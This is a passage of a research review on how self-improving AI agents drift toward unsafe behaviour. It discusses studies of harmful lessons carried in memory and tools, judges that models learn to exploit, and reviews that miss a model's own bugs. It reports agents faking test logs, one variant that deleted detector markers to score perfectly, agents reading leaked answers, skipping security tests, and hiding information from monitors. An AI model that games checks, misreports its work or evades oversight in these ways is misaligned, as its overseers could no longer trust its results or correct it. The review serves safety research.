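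The agent then writes a note telling itself to change locked settings files through the installer in future. The note doesn't mention that the agent was working on a disposable test machine, where nobody minded. After a few more successes, the agent turns the note into a script and makes the script a standard step in its repairs. A later version that runs this step on the company's payment server can see only the script and its excellent record. The script doesn't mention a permission check, so a person who reads it without knowing its history may also miss the problem.

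By then, deleting the original note changes nothing, because the script no longer depends on it. Gong and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much risk remains after the source of a fault is gone. Researchers would let an agent adapt to a known bad input, then remove the input but keep everything the agent had built from it.

The original behaviour doesn't have to break a rule. In another of Gong and colleagues' examples, a robot learns a fast reaching movement in an empty workspace and later uses it near people. They also cite EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links unauthorised actions to agents' false memories of having permission.

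### Why success gives drift a direction

Let $q_t$ be the share of an agent's stored repairs that bypass a check at cycle $t$. Let $w_b$ be the average score of repairs that bypass checks and $w_c$ the average score of those that comply. If the agent reuses and copies repairs in proportion to their scores, then

$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \frac{w_b}{w_c}\cdot\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

Suppose repairs that bypass checks finish 80 jobs in 100, and compliant ones finish 60 because some of them are still waiting for an answer. The odds of a bypass then grow by a third every cycle. If 1% of repairs bypass a check at the start, about 15% do after ten cycles and 76% after twenty. An evaluator that always picked the top scorer would increase that share faster.

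This happens only if safety lowers performance and the evaluator doesn't score safety. If asking for permission didn't lower the score, the two scores would be equal and the share would change only by chance. If the evaluator took 30 points off for each bypass, the score would be 50 with a bypass and 60 without, and bypasses would become rarer every cycle. A bypass that raised the score by more than 30 points would still score higher. Gong and colleagues suggest building security checks into the selection step, so that unsafe changes are rejected however high they score. Those checks would still cover only the violations that somebody thought to check for.

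The formula predicts that agents rewarded only for finishing tasks will become less cautious, even if none of the tasks is harmful. It can't predict how fast they will drift, because real agents don't copy their notes in exact proportion to a score.

### Memories of harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with seven language models whose weights never changed. The agents practised on harmless tasks, either using websites or doing chores in a simulated house, and saved short lessons from them. Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on, and added the most relevant lessons to the prompt. For the alarm clock task, the retrieved lessons were to concentrate on the objects the task needs and not to worry about unnecessary steps. These lessons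 are sensible for tidying a kitchen but don't cover when to stop.

The table gives the percentage of dangerous tasks on which four of the agents behaved unsafely, before and after they saved lessons from a fixed set of practice tasks.

| Model | Browser tasks | Other web tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
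| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Unsafe behaviour rose for all seven models on all three tests, which is hard to explain by chance. Claude's six-point rise on the browser test could be luck on its own, because that test has only 100 tasks.

Longer prompts can make models less reliable regardless of content, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with padding of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agent saved lessons as it worked, GPT-4o's rate on browser tasks was 37% originally, 38% with the padding and 51% with the lessons, which indicates that the content of the lessons caused the increase.

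Some of the increase came from greater competence rather than reduced caution. Annotators looked for the main cause in cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. Usually the agent had followed a procedure from the lessons in a setting where it was dangerous. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent write its plan in the correct format. Those agents had seemed safe partly because they were incompetent. The operator still faces more risk, though the agent may be no more willing to do harm than before.

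Zhao and colleagues measured how unsafe behaviour accumulated by testing the household agents after every 20 practice tasks. It rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original rate. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks on websites, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to just over 55%. They describe this as a continued decline in safety, but three points is a small change over so many tasks.

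These curves resemble the earlier calculation with $a = 0.9$, in which something in the loop limits the total loss. One likely limit is that the agent reads only three lessons at a time, however many it has saved. When Zhao and colleagues let it read seven or nine, it behaved less safely than with one or three. An operator who let agents read more of their own history, hoping to improve their work, might therefore raise the level at which the curve flattens.

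### Four routes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for the same kind of loss in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They call unintended harmful change in a self-improving agent "misevolution". Their results come from different systems and tests, so they don't show which of the four routes is the most dangerous.

To test the model itself, Shao and colleagues used systems that generate their own training tasks. In one, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model trained this way became less safe, including a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. They also trained two models of 7 billion weights for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The smoothed safety scores fell fairly steadily, as in the progressive misalignment described earlier, though no cue or praise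 was involved. Another system, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

The memory results include the largest loss in a strong model. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that produced working malicious code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the lost refusals led to failed or harmless answers. Shao and colleagues tested this agent only at the beginning and the end, and three rounds are too few to show how the loss would develop.

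They also wrote 40 short histories of past jobs by hand, each with a pattern that had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In one, a medical assistant had often earned good feedback by reassuring people. When a user reported having been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that followed a harmful pattern in more than 60% of cases, while none of the seven did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the test measures how readily a model follows misleading memories, not how often an agent would form them.

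A simulated customer-service agent's safety score held steady for 50 rounds. Before round 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating and concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. This was one agent tested on ten questions, so the round number means little, but it does show that an agent can suddenly become less safe because of what it keeps in memory. Zhao and colleagues' agents changed early because they learned the same lesson from nearly every practice task, which was to proceed with the task. This agent changed after a single mistake earned it a high rating.

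Tools often caused faults when agents reused them in a new setting. One agent wrote a tool to strip personal details from customer records and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks, where a tool made for the first task might be risky in the second, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The worst, GPT-4o, did so in 76%. Each pair covers a single reuse, so the experiment shows that faults can carry over from one task to the next, but not whether they build up over many.

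Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and offered them to agents as possible tools. The most careful of six models rejected only 7.3% of these copies. The agents had this weakness from the start, so it is not drift, but it lets harmful code into a system that will then keep it.

A program spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow, or sequence of steps, that solved the most coding exercises. Refusals of requests for malicious code then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow was to write three answers and choose the best. It looked harmless, but the choosing step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious software tended to be the one that worked.

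### Is there a tipping point?

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents' safety falls slowly up to some point and then collapses. Their data give only limited support for this, but if it is true, an operator who had seen only the slow decline would be badly misled.

Han and colleagues tested an agent that could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. The penalty for using the tool was 0.5 units larger than for reasoning alone. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. The agent saw between zero and five easy problems before being tested on hard ones. It ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, both as released and after two kinds of training that encouraged tool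 use. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO rewards its successful attempts. The table shows how often each version used the tool on hard problems.

| Easy problems seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |

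Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop in tool use between two and three easy problems, but in their figures it comes between one and two for the first two versions and between zero and one for GRPO. Tool use then keeps declining by smaller amounts, so the change is gradual, with no apparent threshold. Calling it a loss of alignment is also a stretch, since the agent has picked up a habit that suits easy problems and applied it to hard ones. The result is still discouraging for training as a remedy, because both trained versions started out more accurate than the original model on hard problems and ended up less accurate.

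A second experiment built a threshold into its rules. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, every colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore had a positive expected return if success was more likely than not. When success required only two or four colluders, early successes led the other agents to join. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When success required six or eight, early failures made the agents less willing to collude, and collusion often fell almost to zero. With a threshold of four, DPO lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% and GRPO lowered it to 35.7%, but the rates rose again as the agents saw one another succeed.

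These games last three rounds, and in at least one of them "colluding" meant sharing information, which isn't obviously wrong. They show how a bad practice could spread through a group once enough members benefit from it, but not that any real group of agents is close to that happening. Gong and colleagues cite more worrying work in which agents with fixed weights, given repeated feedback on their tasks, developed hidden ways to pass on confidential information despite rules against it and monitoring of their messages.

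The results of Han and colleagues' third experiment are more favorable to training. Each agent had instructions to push a negotiated number either up or down. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly gave way to the other side. GPT-based agents mostly held out until about the third round, then gave way faster. Agents trained with DPO to stick to their roles rarely broke them in any round.

### Did the saved changes cause the failures?

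Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent that fails a safety test after improving itself might have failed anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by pairing each self-improving agent with one that saved no changes.

Das and colleagues had agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files including emails, calendars, health records and finances. Each agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could revise its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. It then did five safety tests with no further changes allowed. For example, a practice task may be to prepare for a medical appointment, which requires combining details from several files. A later test may be a request from an employer that involves the same files but calls for much less disclosure. The agents were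 told whether they had completed the practice tasks but never whether they had acted safely, a condition under which selection should favour carelessness.

Across three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), the self-improving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanged partners. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the partners failed none.

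The zero is misleading. Das and colleagues started with tests that unchanged agents passed, then rewrote each test up to five times in search of a version that only the self-improving agent would fail. This is a good way to find out whether such failures exist, but it can't show how common they are. For that, the better comparison includes every version of a test that the search tried:

| Outcome | Test versions |
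|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-improving agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged agent failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The failure rates are then 32% for the self-improving agents and 24% for their partners. More than half of the self-improving agents' failures were on tests that their partners also failed. In 514 cases only the self-improving agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. If the saved changes had made no difference, these counts would be about equal, and the gap is much too large to be chance. The difference of 272 is about a quarter of the self-improving agents' failures. Even that may overstate the effect of the saved changes, because the search was rewriting tests to catch those agents and many of the versions closely resemble one another.

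So self-improvement did make these assistants less safe, but by much less than one would infer from 316 to zero. The comparison covers all of an agent's saved changes together. To show that a particular script caused failures, researchers would need a second agent that differed only in that script, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. They also relied on an AI judge, Kimi K2.5, to decide which failures came from earlier changes. Because they ran the safety tests only after the practice tasks, their results don't show whether the damage grew with each task.

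Their examples fit the account of skills that lose their history. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when the caller asked it to, though the safe default would have been to always hide them. In other cases, a rule meant for one job became a rule for "all future" jobs. Agents that could change their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that could change their instructions and 37.1% for those that could change how they handled memory.

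### How much the remedies restored

The simplest remedies are warnings in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as reference material and decide each case for themselves. They also added an instruction to consider safety at the step where the system chooses between answers.

| Warning added to | Measure | Before self-improvement | After | With the warning | Share of loss recovered |
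|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's saved strategies | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Hand-written job histories | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow's choosing step | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Each warning was only a sentence or two long and recovered about a quarter of the loss. A warning worked much better against malicious code in outside projects, where it raised the best model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. Those models could evidently recognise much of the bad code but didn't check for it without a warning.

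Extra safety training did little to restore an Absolute-Zero model whose weights had drifted. The model's share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones and controlled what the agents remembered about them. Memories of carrying out the harmful tasks made the agents steadily less safe. Memories of refusing them prevented most of this decline in safety, even when mixed with memories of carrying them out, but the agents also refused or failed more of the harmless tasks. An operator who values finished work would be tempted to remove the memories of refusing, and an automated evaluator that scores only completed tasks would rate the agents higher without them.

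A monitor can catch some of the remaining failures before they do harm. Das and colleagues built one that reads an agent's written reasoning. On Kimi K2.5 it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures due to changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those due to tools and skills, because a tool can do harm by itself while the agent's reasoning about it is innocent. The monitor also needs access to the reasoning, which was encrypted for Grok 4.3.

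Checking tools before an agent saves them might therefore work better. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for known weaknesses and having another model review it whenever the agent uses it in a new context, but they didn't test this. Gong and colleagues describe a system called MemTX that separates recording something from deciding to believe it, and records what each belief depends on. With such a record, the coding agent's owners could have traced the script on the payment server back to the disposable test machine.

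### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built in 2025, keeps this kind of record for an agent's entire code. Its name combines Darwinian evolution with the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

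The system starts with one coding agent, which has a frozen language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A language model reads the record of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement, which the parent makes by editing a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents.

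After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better ways of viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only immediate gains, like the overnight coding agent's, would have discarded them before they could lead to the best agent.

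These gains accumulated over many cycles. The scores measured only coding, so it is unknown whether safety changed. The selection step resembles the one that made Shao and colleagues' workflow less safe, but it may not have had the same effect here.

The best-known failure came from a side experiment. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and even produced fake test logs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a detector that used special markers in the agent's logs to tell real tool use from invented. Some variants reduced the problem, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not identify any tool use, so it reported no invented tool use.

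This was the best agent by score alone. The researchers discovered what it had done because the archive held every version and every change to the code, so they could look up the edit that had produced the perfect score. A person still had to be suspicious of the result and read the change, because the archive didn't flag it automatically. That is feasible for one surprising score in a small experiment, but it would be much harder with thousands of changes a day, or with a cheat that raised the score by only two points.

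The archive also keeps faulty agents available as parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues limited the possible damage by running everything in isolated environments with time limits and human oversight.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, which favours changes that improve performance several generations later. If the scores leave out safety, it could also favour a shortcut that helps only once later versions build on it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets members of a population share their experience, so a bad lesson could spread without passing from parent to child. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system rewrite the procedure that produces its changes.

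## When the tests and the update procedure change too

In most of the experiments so far, the model or agent changed while the tests and the procedure for changing it stayed the same. Some systems also change the tests and the procedure, so a higher score may only mean that the test got easier.

### Three ways for bad changes to get through

An evaluator that never changes can still push a system in a bad direction if it has a blind spot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by giving the AI judge in each training run one deliberate bias, in favour of certain words, a certain format, a certain tone, or answers that praised themselves. Models learned to exploit the word and self-praise biases on both of the two sets of tasks used, but they did not exploit the tone bias on one set or the format bias on the other, so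 a blind spot doesn't always lead to drift. Models that exploited a bias did worse at the tasks they had trained on than models trained with an unbiased judge. Some of them lost little on general tests, however, so an operator who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

An evaluator can also learn from what it has approved. Suppose the coding agent's owners use a model to judge repairs, and retrain it every week on the repairs it passed. If it passed a few that bypass a permission check, the next version learns from them as examples of good work and will probably pass more. Gong and colleagues call a change in the criteria for judging updates "evaluator drift". This drift is harder to correct than a fixed bias, because by the tenth week the owners are no longer using the model they checked in the first.

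A system may also rewrite the rules for admitting later changes. Suppose an agent proposes one change a night, one proposal in ten bypasses a permission check, and a security test catches nine in ten of those. About one bypass would get through in 100 nights. But the security test is slow, and on the twentieth night the agent proposes skipping it for "internal" scripts, which include nearly everything it writes. Skipping the test leaves time to work on more practice bugs, so the agent's score goes up and it keeps the change. About eight bypasses get through in the remaining 80 nights. Even if the owners find and delete all eight, more can get through while the weaker rule remains in place.

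Unlike a bad script, which affects only the jobs that use it, a bad rule for admitting changes affects every later change, including changes to the rule itself. Gong and colleagues add that safety tests designed for the original updater may not cover the changes its successor proposes.

### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding language models, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model being trained also grades its own answers. It writes several answers to a request, scores them against written criteria, and trains on pairs made up of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. The trained model then writes and grades the next round. Because the model uses the same weights for both tasks, training it to write differently can also change how it grades.

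Meta-rewarding models, from later the same year, are also trained directly to judge. The model compares its own judgements and learns to prefer the better ones. This addresses the worry that a model's grading might not keep up with its writing. But the same weights decide which judgement is better, so the training still depends on the model's own judgement.

Later work suggests that a model's own judge can become a poor guide quickly. For *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers had a model with 4 billion weights answer school mathematics questions and train on the verdicts of a judge that didn't have the correct answers. The judge passed 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% after it. The share of correct answers was 20.9% before and 20.2% after. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, the share of wrong answers it passed must have risen from

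$$\frac{0.716-0.209}{1-0.209} \approx 0.64 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.938-0.202}{1-0.202} \approx 0.92$$

In a control experiment with the same algorithm and data, the researchers rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's results stayed about level, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts. The inflation did not keep growing over five rounds, as the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy was roughly flat. The effect was also weaker in a Llama model whose judge was strict to begin with, passing only 13% of its wrong answers, which left less room for exploitation.

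In other cases accuracy falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. When the model evaluated itself, its reasoning improved strongly at first. But when training continued long after the gains had stopped, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model seems to have learned to exploit the evaluator's tendency to say yes. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

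A pass rate can rise because the judge's standard has slipped or because the answers have become more persuasive to an unchanged judge. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to give the old and new judges the same answers.

### When the optimiser is part of what it optimises

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, describe what changes when an agent can edit its whole design. They write the design at step $t$ and the rule for the next one as

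$$W_t = (G_t, \Pi_t, \Omega_t, \mathcal{A}_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_t(W_t, \phi_t, r_t)$$

$G_t$ is the workflow, $\Pi_t$ the rules by which its parts communicate, and $\Omega_t$ the system's objectives and the limits on what it may change. $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the procedure that makes the changes, using a score $\phi_t$ and the raw feedback $r_t$. This procedure produces the next design and is also part of the design it changes. Lin and colleagues call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse", meaning that what does the improving is no longer separate from what it improves.

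Computer security normally depends on rules that a program can't change. An ordinary program can't rewrite the operating system's access rules, so people can rely on those rules however often the program changes. A system that edits its whole design can also edit or remove its safety filter. If the filter slows the system down or rejects some high-scoring answers, removing it raises the score, and selection favours the version without it. A safety certificate for $W_t$ also loses its value, because the operator may be running a later design.

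On this account, self-rewarding models are a milder case because they judge their own training data but don't rewrite the judging mechanism. Lin and colleagues also see a weaker form of the problem in systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms but leaves the outer loop to its designers.

This argument is based on how such systems are built and doesn't measure how often filters disappear. It also depends on the system being able to edit the filter and on the score ignoring what the filter protects, both of which an operator can influence. The line disappears only as far as the system's permission to edit extends, so "collapse" need not happen to every self-modifying system.

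### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but a fixed, hand-written procedure determines what it improves next. That works for coding, since an agent that gets better at fixing programs also gets better at fixing itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that other skills don't carry over. An agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code, so their system can rewrite the improvement procedure as well.

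A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing research papers. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. At first, the task agent makes just one call to a language model. The meta agent initially receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and it may change any of the code. The archive and the way of choosing parents come from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

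On coding exercises, the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved substantially at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, including on held-out test tasks. Among other changes, the meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions. These improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to grading olympiad-level mathematics, where they were still good at producing better task agents. Nearly all of this benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent.

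That result matters for drift because harmful tendencies in an improvement procedure may carry over as well as useful ones. An operator who discards a task agent for behaving badly but keeps the meta agent that produced it may have kept the source of the fault. The transfer experiment measured performance, so it does not show whether harmful tendencies carry over.

Zhang and colleagues kept the language model's weights and the tests fixed. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, but let the system revise it in preliminary trials. A hyperagent could therefore change how it generated proposals but not how the system graded them. The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with human oversight, and they don't claim to have shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

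### Claude reviewing Claude's code

At Anthropic, the same family of models now does much of the updater's work and some of the evaluator's. Claude writes most of the company's merged code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they are merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test which found that, if this reviewer had checked every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai chat service before they reached users.

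This result is useful because each of those bugs had got past the company's skilled engineers. But bugs that cause incidents get noticed, and drift may cause no incidents for a long time. The figure also doesn't include false alarms. Most importantly, Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching its engineers' mistakes, which suggests that people wrote much of the code. Claude may be worse at catching its own mistakes, because whatever led it to write a bug may also lead it to overlook the bug.

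The difference could be large. Suppose a codebase has 100 serious bugs, 80 of them in code that Claude wrote. A reviewer that catches a third of all bugs finds about 33. If it catches a third of the bugs in human-written code but only a tenth of those in Claude's, it finds about 15. The retrospective figure can't show which case better describes reviews of the code Anthropic merges today.

Upgrades could make this worse, because if the company moves the writer and the reviewer to the same new model, both acquire any new blind spot at the same time. Having the previous model review some of the new code as well would be an easy precaution. Using another company's model might help too, but probably less than one would hope, since in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, judges from other model families shared the blind spot of the model's own judge.

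Some evidence suggests that a Claude judge doesn't simply favour Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked a Claude judge, which could see how the work turned out, whether the researcher or a Claude model had proposed the better next step. The judge chose the best model's step 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's step was strong, it chose the models' steps only about 20% of the time. A judge with a strong bias towards Claude would probably have preferred it in both sets, though a small bias is still possible.

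People could review everything instead, but Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. Automated review relieves the bottleneck, but the operator then depends more on the automated reviewer having different blind spots from the code's writer.

### Must safety decay in a closed group?

Anthropic's staff can still overrule Claude. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when nobody outside a group of AI agents can correct it. They claim that a group can't continuously improve itself, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time.

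Their argument starts from an ideal standard, $\pi^*$, which gives the probability that each possible text should have if the agents kept to human standards of safety. $P_t$ gives the probabilities of the texts from which the agents learn in round $t$. The loss of safety is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| P_t)$, the same measure of distance that appeared in self-distillation. If $\Theta_t$ is the state of all the agents, isolation means that

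$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \pi^*) = P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t)$$

In other words, the next state depends on the current one and on chance, with no fresh information from the human standard. A theorem of information theory then gives

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \leq I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the agents' state reveals about the standard. It can't increase, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover detail that the first copy lost.

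The two sides can be equal, however, so this doesn't yet prove that anything decays. For that, Wang and colleagues need two more steps. In each round the agents train on $N$ texts of their own. If some safe behaviour $A$ has a probability of only about $1/N$, the sample will often miss it, as happens to rare phrases in model collapse. They then assume that when the sample contains neither $A$ nor anything similar, training makes $A$ less likely:

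$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P_{t+1}(A)\bigr] \leq (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N$$

Here $\eta$ is the fraction lost and $r_N$ is a remainder. As $A$ fades, the group moves away from the standard.

This argument depends heavily on what counts as similar. If practising one kind of refusal preserves other kinds, a sample will usually contain something that supports $A$. The safety measure also treats any narrowing as a loss. For example, a group that answered every request with "I can't help with that" would be very far from $\pi^*$ even though it would be almost harmless.

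The proof depends on isolation in a more interesting way. If a person removes bad texts before the agents learn from them, the equation for isolation no longer holds and the argument doesn't apply. But isolation alone isn't enough for decay either. Suppose the agents carry an evaluator $J_0$ that they have no means of editing. It is part of $\Theta_t$, so the group is still isolated, and yet at every round

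$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_t) \geq I(\pi^*; J_0)$$

The evaluator's information about human standards stays in the system, but it helps only if the agents' updates have to pass the evaluator. Decay is therefore not inevitable in every closed group. Wang and colleagues formally conclude that degradation is the typical outcome if some safe behaviours have already become rare, which is a weaker claim than their headline one.

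The researchers ran two closed systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. In one, an agent that set questions and an agent that answered them trained each other. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a method designed to defeat refusals. In the first system, the harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The agents with memory lost their resistance to these attacks more slowly, but their answers to questions that tested truthfulness got worse faster.

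These losses agree with the earlier findings on weights and memory. But the initial harmfulness of 3.6 means the attack was already working well, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary refusals. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group that received outside correction, so they can't show that isolation caused the decline.

The paper also gives examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. Others welcomed a proposal to replace English with a language built from 256 symbols. These examples are weak evidence for the theorem. People set up the agents and can tell them what to post, so the network isn't isolated, and a joke religion isn't clearly a failure. There is better support for the more modest claim that nobody should assume a closed group will stay safe by default.

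### An evaluator outside the loop

Wang and colleagues' first proposed remedy is an outside verifier that filters what the agents produce before they learn from it. The verifier could apply fixed rules, which take few resources to apply but miss new kinds of harm, or rely on people, who notice more but are slow. They also suggest making the agents' output more random to keep it varied. This might stop rare behaviours from disappearing, but their inequality implies that it can't supply any new information about human standards.

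An outside evaluator doesn't have to check everything. Correct answers for 1% of the prompts were enough to stabilise the self-evaluating model, at least in subjects that have correct answers, such as mathematics. The system also shouldn't choose the tasks used to evaluate it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) measures progress on tasks that the system doesn't select, so that it can't raise its score by setting itself easier goals.

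An evaluator meant to be outside the system can still leak answers to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early benchmark runs in which agents could read the results of past evaluations, which had been left in their workspaces. At least one agent found the expected answers there and used them. Across six sets of tests, runs that exploited such leaks always scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs. A perfect score is easy to spot, but an agent that copied only one answer in twenty might have gone unnoticed.

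An outside judge may also be unreliable. The same researchers tuned an AI judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a sample of 15 code directories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The operator therefore has to keep paying people to label new cases, both to check the judge and because fixed tests don't cover the new things the system learns to do.

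### Scoring old and new versions both ways

If the evaluator has to change, the operator can still separate its changes from the system's by keeping the old versions of both. This extends the overlap that Gong and colleagues recommend between old and new tests. Suppose a coding agent's first version got a safety score of 95% from the original judge, and its fortieth version gets 96% from the current judge. Safety seems to have improved slightly until the owners fill in the other two scores:

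| | Original judge | Current judge |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the agent | 95% | 99% |
| Fortieth version of the agent | 85% | 96% |

Both judges agree that the agent has become less safe, by ten points according to the original and three according to the current one. The reported gain of one point is the sum of the agent's loss and the judge's leniency:

$$96 - 95 = \underbrace{(85 - 95)}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{(96 - 85)}_{\text{judge}} = -10 + 11$$

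The current judge is four points more lenient towards the agent's first version but 11 points more lenient towards its fortieth, which would make sense if the judge had adapted to the agent's recent work.

The table doesn't show which judge is right. The original judge might be giving lower scores to a new but safe way of working, so people need to look at the cases on which the two disagree. Forty versions and forty judges make 1,600 combinations, so in practice an operator would rescore only a few old versions each time the judge changes. If both judges miss the same fault, none of the four numbers will reveal it. Gong and colleagues also want the search effort to be equal when operators compare newly discovered faults.

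### Parts the system can't change

An operator can also restrict what the system may edit. In Gong and colleagues' example, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not change the security tests or give itself more permissions. Proposed changes stay in a separate copy until they have passed. Changes to the evaluator or the updater need the strictest treatment, with approval from a person or system that the change can't modify or replace. Under that rule, the agent in the earlier example could still have proposed skipping the slow security test, but it could not have approved its own proposal on the basis of a better coding score.

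Protecting a test doesn't protect everything the test relies on. A Darwin Gödel Machine variant defeated a check for invented tool use by removing the log markers that the check needed. A protected check may also be in the wrong place. Lin and colleagues studied Hermes, an open-source agent designed to modify itself. Its built-in security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that went through the agent's self-modification process. Those attacks were deliberate, but an accidental harmful change by the agent could take the same route.

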